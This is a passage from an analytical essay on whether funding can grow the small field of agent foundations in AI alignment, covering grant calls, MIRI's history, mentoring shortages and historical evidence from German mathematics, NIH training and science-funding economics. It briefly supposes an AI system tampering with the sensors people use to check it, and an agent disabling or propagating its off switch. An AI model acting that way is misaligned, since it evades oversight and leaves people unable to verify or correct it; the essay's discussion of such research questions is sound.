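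Other large calls for proposals have the same limitation. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants supported research on aligning systems more capable than people, much of it suited to machine learning researchers who could run experiments. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme issued theory calls for mathematicians and computer scientists who could develop formal languages for describing the world and specifying what an AI system may do in it. Many applicants to either would be good evidence that money attracts people from those disciplines to alignment, but much weaker evidence that it attracts people who could work out what corrigibility means.

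Agent foundations is so small that it could benefit without a noticeable change in the total number of applications to the Alignment Project. If just 1% of applicants had proposed work on it, that would have been eight applications, about as many as the total staff of the three specialist groups in 2025.

A new call will soon provide another comparison. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation offered up to $10 million for research on the risks from large numbers of interacting AI agents (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). Applications closed in August, and the foundation expects to announce the awards this autumn. Some of the work could be theoretical, such as explaining how networks of agents become unstable. But the call also covers realistic test environments, protocols for agents to identify each other, and ways to monitor agents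 in use, so we will probably learn more from the results about computer scientists than about agent foundations researchers.

A second round of the Alignment Project would have been more informative, because it could have shown whether the unsuccessful applicants of 2025 came back with better proposals and whether new people had started work in the meantime. When UK AISI announced the first grants, it promised to open another round in the summer of 2026, and in March its *Our priority research areas* still gave that date. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

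## Did past funding and career signals make researchers scarce?

Critics of the large funders think few strong people apply to work in agent foundations because it has few posts to take or return to. A complexity theorist, by contrast, can try alignment research for a year and then go back to her old subject. The critics argue that funders make few grants for theory, so there are few posts, and newcomers notice this and choose other work. Some years later, they say, there are fewer strong theorists, and funders conclude from the short list of applicants that talent is scarce.

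Whether this chain would shrink a field depends on how many people start training for each post and what share of them become strong applicants. Suppose two people start training for every theory post, one in four becomes a strong applicant, and funders then pay for as many posts as they saw strong applicants. Twenty posts attract 40 trainees, who produce ten strong applicants. The next round therefore has ten posts and produces five strong applicants, and the round after that produces two or three. But if three people start training for every post and half of them succeed, 20 posts become 30 and then 45.

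Critics of the funders think too few people enter the field because posts are scarce and insecure, while sceptics about the field think too few succeed because the problems are too hard. Either would shrink the pool of applicants in the same way, so a small pool doesn't show which explanation is right.

### The early grants

Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety in 2015. It first funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had developed agent foundations, in 2016, with a grant of $500,000. Around the same time, it gave about ten times as much to Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to groups at universities and $30 million to OpenAI, so MIRI received less than a tenth of the total. These figures come from a history of the field by an agent foundations researcher who thinks Open Philanthropy badly misjudged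 MIRI and admits to having a stake in the question.

Daniel Dewey, who assessed this research for Open Philanthropy, said in 2017 that agent foundations had won little support among AI researchers. He therefore doubted that it would attract new people to the field, and he thought MIRI was about the right size. This is close to what the critics describe, since the subject's small following became a reason not to pay for more of it. Most AI researchers at the time did not take the risk from very capable AI seriously, so their lack of interest was poor evidence about the mathematics. Dewey's reasoning is easier to defend if other scientists are the best judges available when a theory can't yet be tested.

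By 2025 Open Philanthropy worried instead that the subject was more appealing than tractable, and that its own staff might misjudge proposals. If anything, it thought the subject attracted too many people, so it wasn't mistaking a short list of applicants for a lack of talent.

### What newcomers could see

According to one critic of Coefficient Giving, many promising people would prefer to work on theory but do experimental research they expect to achieve little, because that is where the jobs are. The critic had recently met two people who had more or less burned out this way. This is second-hand evidence about two people, from someone who wants funders to spend more on theory, but it describes the most important step in how past funding could have made researchers scarce.

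A physics doctoral student described a related problem in a discussion of who should work on alignment. The student had persuaded a research institute to keep paying for physics projects, but was worried about AI and willing to be an underpaid assistant to someone with large theoretical ambitions. The student couldn't see anyone to work for. The only route the student knew of was to apply to MATS, the large fellowship, which seemed likely to lead to research on whatever was easiest to make progress on.

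Short grants can also put people off. An Open Philanthropy programme paid for study and career changes, mostly for less than a year. A critic whose own organisation could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money advised people not to leave a job for one year of its funding. Changing careers usually takes longer than that, and the critic feared that a second year might depend on fitting the funder's politics or protecting its reputation. The critic suggested asking for two or three years of funding, or finding a backup funder.

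A member of Open Philanthropy's staff replied that these grants were one-off by default and that recipients generally knew this, and guessed that most recipients found paid work within a year. One-off grants make sense as a way into a field with plenty of vacancies. But a theorist whose grant runs out after nine months will probably find that most vacancies are in experimental work, so a programme can place nearly everyone it funds in jobs and still move people out of theory.

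The critic also warned that, as far as they could tell, many of the people who shaped the field, including Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, could not get money from Open Philanthropy. Both have since joined Resolution, which Coefficient Giving supports with its largest technical grant. The critic may have been right at the time, but someone who gave up on theory because of that warning would have acted on a signal that lasted only a couple of years.

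Some of the discouragement came from theorists themselves. When Gillen announced Resolution's new team, he wrote that its work would probably not be very useful if superintelligence arrived soon, and that he generally considered delaying superintelligence a higher priority than technical safety research. A student who trusts him might well go into policy, even if there are plenty of grants for theory. AI companies also pay far more than research charities, and funders of theory can do little about that.

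The signals haven't put everyone off either, since hundreds of people selected the theory track at MATS for summer 2026. If newcomers are still willing to consider theory at that stage, the field may be losing them later, when they look for a job or try to renew a grant.

### How a field can lose its hardest problems

In 2023 John Wentworth argued that alignment grantmakers were short of money. By the end of 2024 he was more worried about which research survived. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who each join a training programme or win a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to report what it knows. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems and produces some small but tangible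 results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

Funding can push researchers out of theory even if nobody dislikes theory, because it is easier to see that a researcher has produced something than to measure whether the work makes anyone safer. Suppose 100 people enter the field, half working on hard problems and half on easy ones, and each year funders renew only those with a visible result. If one in five people on the hard problems has a result in a given year, compared with four in five on the easy ones, then after two years two people are left on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones. Doubling the number of entrants would leave four and 64. The ratio would change only if funders judged people by something other than visible results.

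A larger budget with the same test for renewal would mostly produce more Bobs. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could in principle be the right ones to work on, but his model doesn't depend on whether they are.

He thinks newcomers also select themselves out of harder problems. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check it, and briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensor feedback. She can't see where to start, so she returns to an easier problem and justifies the choice afterwards. She may decide that her work will help with near-term systems, or that those systems will solve the rest.

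Wentworth blames this mainly on recruitment. In his view, most newcomers to alignment had come through effective altruism clubs at universities, whose members were fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks that making any progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc. The degree itself doesn't matter, and he has only an undergraduate one. In a later reply he explained that he meant the range of applied mathematics physicists know more than raw intelligence, since people often start on a hard problem by borrowing a tool from a similar one. He had tried training people without this background and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

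Both funders and critics can find support in Wentworth's view. If he is right, most people who enter through student groups can't do the work, and funders are right to find them unpromising. But he also believes that a decent number of people can do it, many of whom he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. If so, the field has been looking for researchers in the wrong place, and funding more student groups would not help.

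One later reviewer thought he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and that much of what he complained about was researchers sensibly choosing problems they could solve. The reviewer also pointed out that the field, including many approaches to agent foundations, was growing every year. A more favourable reviewer found his account of recruitment insightful but doubted that researchers always need to face the central problem directly, since some do excellent work by following their curiosity.

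An organiser in France had already tried recruiting for ability alone, with an event on corrigibility for medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad and students of the École normale supérieure in Paris. The organiser said that the people who succeeded in the field in the long run were instead those who were already motivated, had read a good deal about the subject and were willing to share their work online. But the event was for students, and a colleague said that they had not tried to find doctoral students, so it is weak evidence about Wentworth's physicists.

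Another participant thought the most important quality was a willingness to stay confused, and pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. Someone else pointed out that if good work can show no results for years, funders will find it hard to decide whom to pay and to persuade donors to keep giving. A funder that renewed grants only for visible results would have dropped both men, but ignoring results would mean also supporting many people who are stuck.

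### What MIRI did with its money

MIRI is the obvious case against the critics, because it had money and still gave up agent foundations. MIRI (2024) reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. It had not needed a formal fundraiser since 2019, because it had received large donations in 2020 and 2021 and had reduced its research plans. It expected to finish 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years. A theory team of five at $200,000 each (invented figures) would have cost $1 million a year, less than a fifth of what MIRI expected to spend in 2024.

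The dates weaken this counterexample, though. By MIRI's own account, it made agent foundations research a main focus in 2013, then from 2017 gave priority to new alignment projects that needed much more engineering. So its spending of $5 million or more from 2019 came after theory had stopped being the main aim. Open Philanthropy's first grant came only in 2016, near the end of the period when theory came first. MIRI could afford a theory team in its richer years, but that doesn't mean it spent most of a large budget on one.

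Garrabrant, Demski and others continued the theoretical work. MIRI's research leaders thought that none of their staff's research directions was promising enough to concentrate on, but that the work was worth funding because nobody had much idea how to make progress. In late 2020 MIRI began to cut back its alignment research, and in 2023 it began shifting towards governance and public communication. In a strategy update early the next year, MIRI (2024) said the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

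The agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. According to MIRI's newsletter, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. The leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funds, but decided against both. In a discussion of the newsletter, a staff member said it was good that the research existed, but that the leaders no longer had enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it.

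MIRI's leaders said that progress was too slow, not that they had run out of money or failed to find recruits. That is partly a judgement about the research and partly a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive. A theory that needs another 20 years will be ready in time if dangerous systems are 30 years away, but not if they are five years away. A funder who expected more time than MIRI did could therefore agree with MIRI about the pace of the research and still fund the work.

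Some researchers MIRI supported thought its way of working had slowed the research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that secrecy had deprived researchers of feedback and, in his impression, slowed them significantly. He added that researchers at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if they got a good enough result, but he was never clear what. Another theorist MIRI had supported thought it had made important progress but missed the chance to make much more. He or she blamed poor organisation and a habit of reinventing things instead of using existing work in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory.

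If they are right, MIRI's record is partly evidence about one employer. In an established science, other laboratories would have done the same research differently, and donors could have compared them. Agent foundations had one main institution for years, so when it gave up, outsiders had little other evidence for judging the field. The same theorist believed many people took MIRI's admission of defeat to mean any such approach was doomed.

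The months after the split are better evidence for the critics. When Demski wrote about leaving, he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet secured any funding. He had spent much of the first half of the year on MIRI's decision process and then on applying for grants and jobs. He set up a page where readers could pay him directly. Its highest tier was at first $50 a month, so he would have needed 167 subscribers at that tier to earn $100,000 a year. One reader warned him that this was a lot for such a small community.

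Supporters also set up AFFINE (Agent Foundations Field Network), which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received only fairly small amounts, and one of the people involved expected the researchers to keep applying for funding separately. They had track records; Demski, for example, had co-written *Embedded Agency*. This counts against the funders' view that the few people who can make progress already find support.

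A graduate deciding what to study in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that she had little chance of a salary if Demski had to ask readers for one. MIRI was hiring then, but for communications and technical governance. Demski and Garrabrant took about two years to find a place together at Resolution, which plans to recruit experienced people before juniors, so the graduate might have to wait even longer.

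### Have funders already tried early-career grants?

One commenter on an online forum wanted grantmakers to give money to young researchers with ideas and ask no questions. The commenter thought that thousands of them had exceptional minds and decent ideas but no way to prove it, and that they would be past their best by the time they had the track records funders look for.

A researcher who had benefited from early-career support disagreed, saying that funders had already tried something similar. They had given grants to people learning new skills or changing careers, and to people continuing their research after MATS. In the researcher's view, none of this funding had produced work that changed the field, and the post-MATS grants seemed to have achieved little. More opportunists were also applying now that people knew about the money. But the researcher had no statistics and called this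 weak evidence, because everyone had known the chance of success was low. The researcher still wanted more grants of some kinds, with a higher bar.

Even a hundred failed grants may be only weak evidence that early-career grants don't work. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that they work, where "work" means that each grant has a 1 in 200 chance of leading to a major advance. If they don't work, the chance is zero. A hundred failures should lower the funder's confidence from 50% to about 38%. If "work" instead meant a 1 in 50 chance, the same failures should lower it to about 12%. Both figures assume that enough time has passed for a success to show. If major results usually take ten years, a few years of failure should hardly change the funder's mind.

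Another researcher replied that most of the earlier grants had been a poor test. The researcher argued that a first period of exploration needs at least two years, with few required results and a clear way to continue, and that funders should not insist on a ready-made research agenda. Funders should also value a good criticism as much as a new proposal, because when there are very many possible approaches, showing that half can't work is at least as useful as guessing at one. The researcher also wanted experienced alignment researchers to take over some of the selection of applicants from grantmakers, using light mentoring over a year or more to see how each applicant's thinking develops.

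The sceptic agreed that this would be a great programme and said it was different from what funders had tried. The sceptic also remembered spending too long looking for original ideas while still misunderstanding what makes alignment hard. That experience supports the case for longer grants. If a researcher on a one-year grant needs six months to learn why earlier approaches failed and two months to apply for her next grant, she has only four months left for her own research.

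The two mostly agreed that short grants had produced little that either of them could point to, and that funders had not properly tried longer grants with fewer requirements. They disagreed about how newcomers should use the time a longer grant would give them. The sceptic wanted them to start by understanding and building on earlier agent foundations research. The other researcher thought most people who do that miss its deeper lessons, and that it matters more to keep asking why each question is worth answering. That researcher also thought alignment was so hard that any such programme was unlikely to work, and would rather have spent the money on delaying AI.

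### What became of people who had early support

The Long-Term Future Fund paid several conceptual researchers early on. Of these, Alexander Turner moved towards experiments, while Vanessa Kosoy and Wentworth still work on theory. But these three are well known, so they aren't a fair sample. Someone who received $30,000, found the problems hopeless and took a software job would be much harder to trace.

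Other people joined or left for reasons that had little to do with grants. One early contributor became a research associate at MIRI's forerunner while working at Google, hoping to do the mathematics of decision theory. He found less of it than he had expected and got many emails about how to save the world. He left the same year, and it isn't clear that more money would have kept him. He still loves the subject but doesn't think it has much to do with the AI systems that companies are building now.

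The researcher whose history gives the early grant figures took up agent foundations at around the time MIRI was parting with its agent foundations team. He had dismissed the subject for his first five years in AI safety, and had worked as a research engineer, a doctoral student in philosophy, a forecaster and a governance researcher. He took it up because he had come to think that most other alignment work no longer aimed at deep understanding. The same move might have been much harder for someone early in a career, without his experience and contacts.

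None of these histories can show what would have happened without the money. Without his grants, Turner might have done the same research on a university stipend or chosen another subject. Suppose a fund supports ten new theorists and four are still in the field five years later. The list of successful applicants would be the same whether all four would have stayed anyway, in which case the grants kept nobody, or only one would have, in which case they kept three.

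Departures are just as hard to interpret. When a theorist moves to experimental work as her grant ends, she may have wanted to stay but found no post, as the critics believe. Or she may have learned, like Wentworth's Alice, that she was making no progress, in which case the grant was useful because it let her find out. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to ask her and also follow similar applicants whom the fund narrowly rejected, as economists have done in other sciences.

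## Can money produce mentors?

A newcomer with a grant still needs someone to tell her when she is working on the wrong problem. An experimental researcher can sometimes learn this from her results within days, but a theorist can prove a correct theorem without learning whether it matters.

Suppose a student defines a corrigible agent as one that gains nothing by disabling its off switch, and spends four months proving that a design meets her definition. An experienced theorist would have asked in the first week why an agent that is indifferent to its off switch would put an off switch in the next system it builds. The student could have found this problem in the literature if she had known which forum posts to read. Learning to ask such questions about an untried definition is much harder, and researchers have written little about how they do it.

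Mentors can also change how many people are worth funding. An experienced alignment researcher once estimated that, with good mentors available, the Long-Term Future Fund should support most people who could get into a doctoral programme in machine learning, and about as many others. But mentors had little time and gave it to the strongest newcomers, so the rest weren't worth funding. If 100 people would meet a fund's standard with a mentor's help, but the available mentors can take only 20, the fund will find 20 good applicants and may conclude that talent is scarce, even though 80 more people could do the work with a mentor.

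The researcher was thinking mainly of mentors who had more ideas than they could pursue and could hand some to students. This arrangement fits agent foundations less well, because a student there often has to help work out what the question is.

### What employers told MATS

MATS has twice interviewed people across AI safety about whom they want to hire. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), MATS staff held 31 interviews with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others. John Teichman of MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Neither account identifies the interviewees, so we can't tell whether any worked on theory. The 2024 report was mostly about research with a strong basis in experiments, and in its view there were few openings for theorists whose work lacked that basis.

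The 2024 report distinguishes "Iterators", who run experiments quickly and learn from the results, from "Connectors", who develop original ideas that link theory to experiments. Connectors are the closest type to conceptual researchers, although most of them also run experiments. Iterators can be useful early on, but Connectors often take a long time to produce anything valuable. They develop by arguing with a range of experts, most of whom are short of time. MATS concluded that training many Connectors would be very costly, with little to show for it along the way.

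Choosing whom to train is also hard. A few interviewees trusted tests of general intelligence or programming, but most thought the only reliable way to identify a strong Connector was for several experts to talk with the person, usually over some weeks. Experts therefore have to spend time on candidates before deciding whom to teach.

Employers weren't asking for many more Connectors in 2024. Small organisations had usually formed around one founder's ideas and wanted people to help test those ideas. MATS saw many inexperienced Connectors applying to its programme but few employers who wanted them, and suspected that the field was attracting too many Connectors. One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Low demand from employers doesn't show that the field has enough people who can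 start new lines of research.

The funders in those interviews thought there were plenty of talented applicants for independent research, which fits awkwardly with the idea of a talent shortage. But they wanted more proposals on a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. They could therefore have considered a theorist talented enough and still not wanted the theorist's proposal for a new agenda.

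By late 2025 the shortage of senior people was clearer. Teichman found that even organisations with money could take on few juniors, because each senior researcher can supervise only so many before quality suffers. These organisations therefore hired people who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from researchers they trusted. This makes it harder for juniors to get the experience they need to become supervisors. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly reports that employers struggled most to find people who could lead work independently.

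Not every supervisor has to be an outstanding researcher. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that someone can be a great research manager without being a great researcher, and that such managers are particularly hard to find. In theory, such a manager could keep a student on schedule and introduce her to the right people, but the student with the flawed definition of corrigibility needed a supervisor who could see the flaw.

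AI systems may make the shortage worse. Employers told Teichman they expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems did more of the experimental work. If employers stop hiring beginners, fewer people will get the practice they need to become senior researchers.

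### When students lost their professors

These interviews show that employers think supervision matters, but able students tend to find good supervisors, so it is hard to tell how much the supervisors contribute. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) separates the supervisors' effect from the students' ability by studying what happened after the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" academics from German universities in 1933. By the end of 1934 the government had removed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors, or 18.3%. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and Berlin lost 5 of its 13, while many departments lost nobody.

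Waldinger studied 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics at 33 German departments between 1923 and 1938. He compared the change in students' results at departments that lost professors with the change at the others. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited the papers its professors published before the dismissals. The table shows the estimated effect of raising that quality by one standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a department and the average.

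| Outcome for the student | Average | Effect of a better department |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any citations in later life | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, especially among students already admitted to a highly selective field. Mentoring accounts for only part of them, since a student in a strong department also gains contacts, seminars and a degree from a better-known university. But conceptual alignment researchers mostly lack these other benefits too.

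The loss seems to have fallen mainly on young researchers. Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of a professor's co-authors, who could be anywhere, strongly affected his productivity, while the quality of his local colleagues had no effect. An established theorist with good collaborators elsewhere may therefore do well working alone on a grant, but a beginner does not yet have such a network.

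Universities also took years to fill most of the empty posts. Few suitable mathematicians were without a job, and the states didn't want to pay a new professor while they were still paying the dismissed one's pension. More money would have solved the pension problem much faster than the shortage of candidates.

Waldinger also concluded that doctoral students do well in large groups, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010). This is more encouraging for a field with few mentors, because a good mentor might be able to take many students. But German mathematics had lectures, textbooks and agreed standards of proof, so students could learn a lot without much attention from their professors. Agent foundations has much less of this.

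### How quickly could mentors multiply?

In a hypothetical field, ten mentors each take two students for two years. If one student in five becomes a mentor, the field gains four mentors and has 14 after two years. At that rate, the number of mentors doubles in about four years.

But some mentors will leave for better-paid work. The table shows what happens if a fixed share leaves each round and nothing else changes.

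| Mentors who leave each round, out of ten | Mentors after one round | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4.1 years |
| 1 | 13 | 5.3 years |
| 2 | 12 | 7.6 years |
| 3 | 11 | 14.5 years |
| 4 | 10 | never |

A funder could therefore do a lot of good by helping to keep existing mentors. Suppose two in ten leave each round. If the funder persuades one of them to stay, the field will have 13 mentors after two years instead of 12. Five extra students would also produce one more mentor, but at $100,000 a year each they would cost $1 million over the two years, and someone would have to find time to teach them. For the same $1 million, the funder could give all ten mentors a raise of $50,000 a year. The raise is at least as good a use if it keeps one person who would have left, though it may not be enough to compete with an AI company.

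The example optimistically assumes that students become mentors as soon as they finish. If they first need four years of their own research, the field has only ten mentors until the sixth year, even if nobody leaves. It has 18 after eight years and 22 after ten. A funder who expects very capable AI systems within seven years would get almost nothing from the second generation.

### Doctors who came to avoid the war

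A training programme at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives some idea of what happens when a field takes in able people who hadn't planned to do research. From 1953, it brought young doctors to the NIH campus for two or three years to work with leading scientists. During the Vietnam War, a place also counted as military service, so many doctors applied to avoid being sent to fight. The share of eligible graduates who applied may have risen from about 20% in 1963 to almost 80% in 1971, though the 1971 figure comes from recollections.

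*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2020) traced the careers of 3,075 men who interviewed for a training programme at the NIH between 1965 and 1975. After training, 69% of the 1,929 who joined took a research job, compared with 46% of the 1,146 who did not. Those who joined also published about twice as many papers over their careers.

The NIH had tried to pick the most promising candidates, so part of this difference was there from the start. For example, those who joined were more likely to have published already. To adjust for this, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to people in each group whose records resembled those of the other group. This shrank the gap in research jobs from 23 percentage points to 17, and those who joined still published about two-thirds more papers. The interviewers may have noticed promise that didn't appear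 in the records, in which case these estimates are too high.

The programme probably worked because of what it taught, since those who joined spent only about six months longer in training overall than those who did not. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who worked there in its early years, thought it important that trainees chose their own problems instead of assisting with their supervisors' research. Critics of alignment funding want something similar for young theorists.

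The selectors found it hard to predict who would do well. One recalled that they mostly had only exam results to go on, because very few candidates had done research. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, believed he got his place partly because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife was a poet. Yet the programme as a whole did well. A funder of theory may not need to pick the best beginners if it can train a fairly large number of able ones well.

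Azoulay and colleagues also counted the junior scientists who had written a paper under each man's supervision and later won one of the NIH's main research grants. Men who had joined the programme trained 0.76 such scientists on average, compared with 0.21 for men who had not. These averages don't adjust for the differences between the groups, but they suggest that training can produce people who train others.

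They also suggest that the mentor example above is optimistic. Even if only the 69% who started in research jobs trained anyone, they would have produced about 1.1 successors each over a whole career, while a mentor in the example who kept taking students for 30 years would produce six. The 1.1 figure is low partly because the NIH has a limited number of grants, so many good trainees won't have won one, and others will have succeeded in companies or abroad. Still, a mentor who produces a new mentor every five years would be exceptional in most sciences.

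Much of the interest disappeared when the draft ended. The NIH couldn't fill its places the following year, and by 1976 the programme had 108 doctors, down from 229 at its peak. Large numbers of able people had joined for a reason unrelated to science, and many stayed in research afterwards. A good salary might attract people to alignment theory in the same way, but the NIH had hundreds of experienced scientists for its recruits to learn from.

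### Grants for two years or more

One researcher proposed longer grants as a better test than earlier career grants. The longer grants would also depend on mentors, because experienced alignment researchers would judge whether each newcomer's thinking was developing well enough for renewal. Each experienced researcher might receive five tokens, each of which would pay for one person for two years.

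The MATS interviews provide some support for this. Employers told Teichman that three months was often too short to distinguish people who could work independently from those who did well only under close supervision. The 2024 report likewise concluded that judging Connectors by their early results would harm their development, and that MATS should be more like a residency for them than a short course. But MATS also decided to favour Iterators when choosing fellows, because they were easier to identify, train and place in jobs. A programme that has to show good results every few months will find it hard not to favour them.

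With ten mentors, the tokens would pay for 50 students at $100,000 a year each, or $10 million over two years. Coefficient Giving could easily afford that. The mentors might struggle, though, because they would each have five students instead of two. Suppose this cuts the share of students who become mentors from one in five to one in ten. Fifty students would then produce five new mentors, compared with four from the original 20. The extra 30 students would cost $6 million and add one mentor. If the share fell below 8%, the larger programme would produce fewer mentors than the smaller one.

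A regranter at Manifund wasn't sure that, even with far more money to give away, stipends of one to three years were a good idea for able young researchers without adequate mentors or useful feedback. The regranter was more willing to fund doctorates, which offer several years of support and a supervisor who benefits if the student does well.

The researcher who proposed the longer grants doubted that many professors would make suitable mentors, and guessed that one or two of about a dozen on one list of AI safety supervisors would happily support a student exploring the hardest problems. Another participant would have recommended three or four from the whole list, if they agreed beforehand not to expect many publications. Both thought that mathematics departments could be more useful than machine learning departments. The doctoral fellowship they were discussing asked applicants for a technical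 specification of their research, which someone still looking for a new question can't write.

Experienced theorists often disagree about what good work is, which is a more serious problem for the proposal than its cost. A mentor who believes that indifference is the right way to achieve corrigibility will probably teach students to refine it. If he is wrong, two of those students may become mentors and teach his mistake to four more. Experimental researchers can also mislead their students, but a failed experiment may reveal the mistake.

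The NIH programme shows how long a mentor's influence can last. Among doctors who later published research, basic science made up 20% of papers by those who had joined the programme, compared with 10% for those who had not. Participants also kept a distinctive way of moving between patients and the laboratory, which became a model for medical researchers across the United States. Azoulay and colleagues regard this as a success, but a bad approach might also have spread if the NIH had taught it just as well.

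Funders could reduce the risk by giving tokens to mentors who disagree with each other, and by having someone other than the student's own mentor decide on renewal. With ten mentors and 20 students, two days of reading and discussion for each student would take each mentor two days a year. A rival mentor might reject every student whose approach he disliked, so he would need a narrower task than judging whether the approach is right. He could ask the student which of her ideas had failed, how she found out, and what she changed as a result.

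## Does funding create researchers in other sciences?

Agent foundations is too small and too young for anyone to measure how its supply of researchers responds to money. Economists have tried to measure this response in physics, engineering and biomedicine, where they can follow thousands of people for decades. In those fields, a new grant sometimes brings in a scientist from another subject or keeps one who was about to leave. But it can also raise the pay of people who would have done the research anyway.

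### When the money goes into pay

Most research and development spending goes to salaries. If the number of scientists can't grow quickly, a government that spends more on research has to bid for the same people, and their pay goes up. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect by comparing US government research spending with survey data on the wages of scientists and engineers.

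Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised pay, particularly in occupations that depended on defence. According to Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001), federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy between 1980 and 1984, which by Goolsbee's estimate raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. Civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such raise, according to *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a commentary on the study. This makes it less likely that engineers' pay was rising in every field.

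A laboratory with $10 million could employ 50 researchers at $200,000 each. If its budget rose by 11%, it could employ 55 at the same pay, but only 52 if pay rose by 6.2%. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well government research spending works may be 30 to 50% too high. Companies without government contracts also have to pay the higher wages, so they may do less research.

This is a short-run result, since it takes more than four years to train a school-leaver as a physicist. Wages also can't show whether higher pay later attracted better people.

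Something similar may be happening in conceptual alignment research. Resolution's agent foundations team mostly hired people already in the field, which gave them steadier jobs without adding to the number of theorists. The money may still have been well spent if some of them would otherwise have left the field.

### Why training places matter

Romer notes that spending on researchers equals their number multiplied by their average wage. If the number can't change, extra spending can only raise the wage. Higher pay might attract more students in the long run, but he argues that American universities hindered this.

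About 12% of white students started university intending to major in the natural sciences and 9% in engineering, but only 8% and 5% graduated in those subjects. Minority students were even more likely to leave these subjects. Universities graded science students more harshly. In a sample of selective universities, 54% of students got an A or a B in the mathematics courses that strong students typically took next, compared with 85% in the equivalent English courses. Romer suspected that universities with a fixed number of science teachers made science degrees harder to finish instead of hiring more teachers.

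Foreign students responded much more strongly than Americans when universities expanded their doctoral programmes. Between 1986 and 1995, the annual number of science and engineering doctorates awarded to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number awarded to non-citizens doubled to 9,000. Domestic supply can also grow, given time. In Britain, the share of 24-year-olds with a science or engineering degree rose from 2.9% in 1975 to 8.5% by the time Romer wrote.

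These are trends, so they can't rule out that many Americans just preferred other careers. Some may not have known what a scientist could earn. Romer had an assistant ask 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering for information, and none sent figures on what their graduates were paid, while seven out of ten business schools did.

Romer wanted the government to pay for more training directly. One of his proposals was a fellowship worth $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study at any university the student chose. The government would offer it to a random selection of promising school-leavers, then later compare them with similar students who got no offer. An alignment funder with more qualified applicants than places could also choose among them at random and compare the two groups later, and would learn more from this than from any of the field's existing records.

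Romer also gives computer science as an example of government policy creating a whole field. It became an academic discipline in the 1960s with public support, and 40 years later he thought people were still discovering how much it was worth. Critics of alignment funders would like agent foundations to develop in the same way, but computer scientists had machines on which to test their ideas and companies that wanted to hire their students.

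### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Training new scientists takes years, so a funder who wants results sooner might prefer to recruit existing ones. The NIH tries to do this within biomedicine. It lets most scientists propose their own projects, but also issues targeted calls, each offering about $2–3 million for work on a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change research direction.

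Myers measured how closely each funding call matched a scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who applied. If scientists are as likely to apply for $1 million on a familiar topic as for $4 million on a less familiar one, it costs roughly $3 million to get them to change topic. His model makes this comparison across many calls and accounts for the number of rivals an applicant expects to face.

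Myers found that scientists would need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their previous work. That is a fairly modest change of topic. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close match to her previous work, while testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about average in similarity. She would need the fourfold increase to choose the second project over the first. The abstract of an early draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost at $1 million a year.

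In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary for general readers, Myers (2019) estimated that a scientist would want about $4 million to change her research by 30%. Changes of that size are common, but $4 million is much more than any of the NIH's usual grants.

The topic of a funding call influenced who applied much more than the money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect on whether a researcher applied as being at the 80th percentile. A call therefore mostly attracts people already close to its subject.

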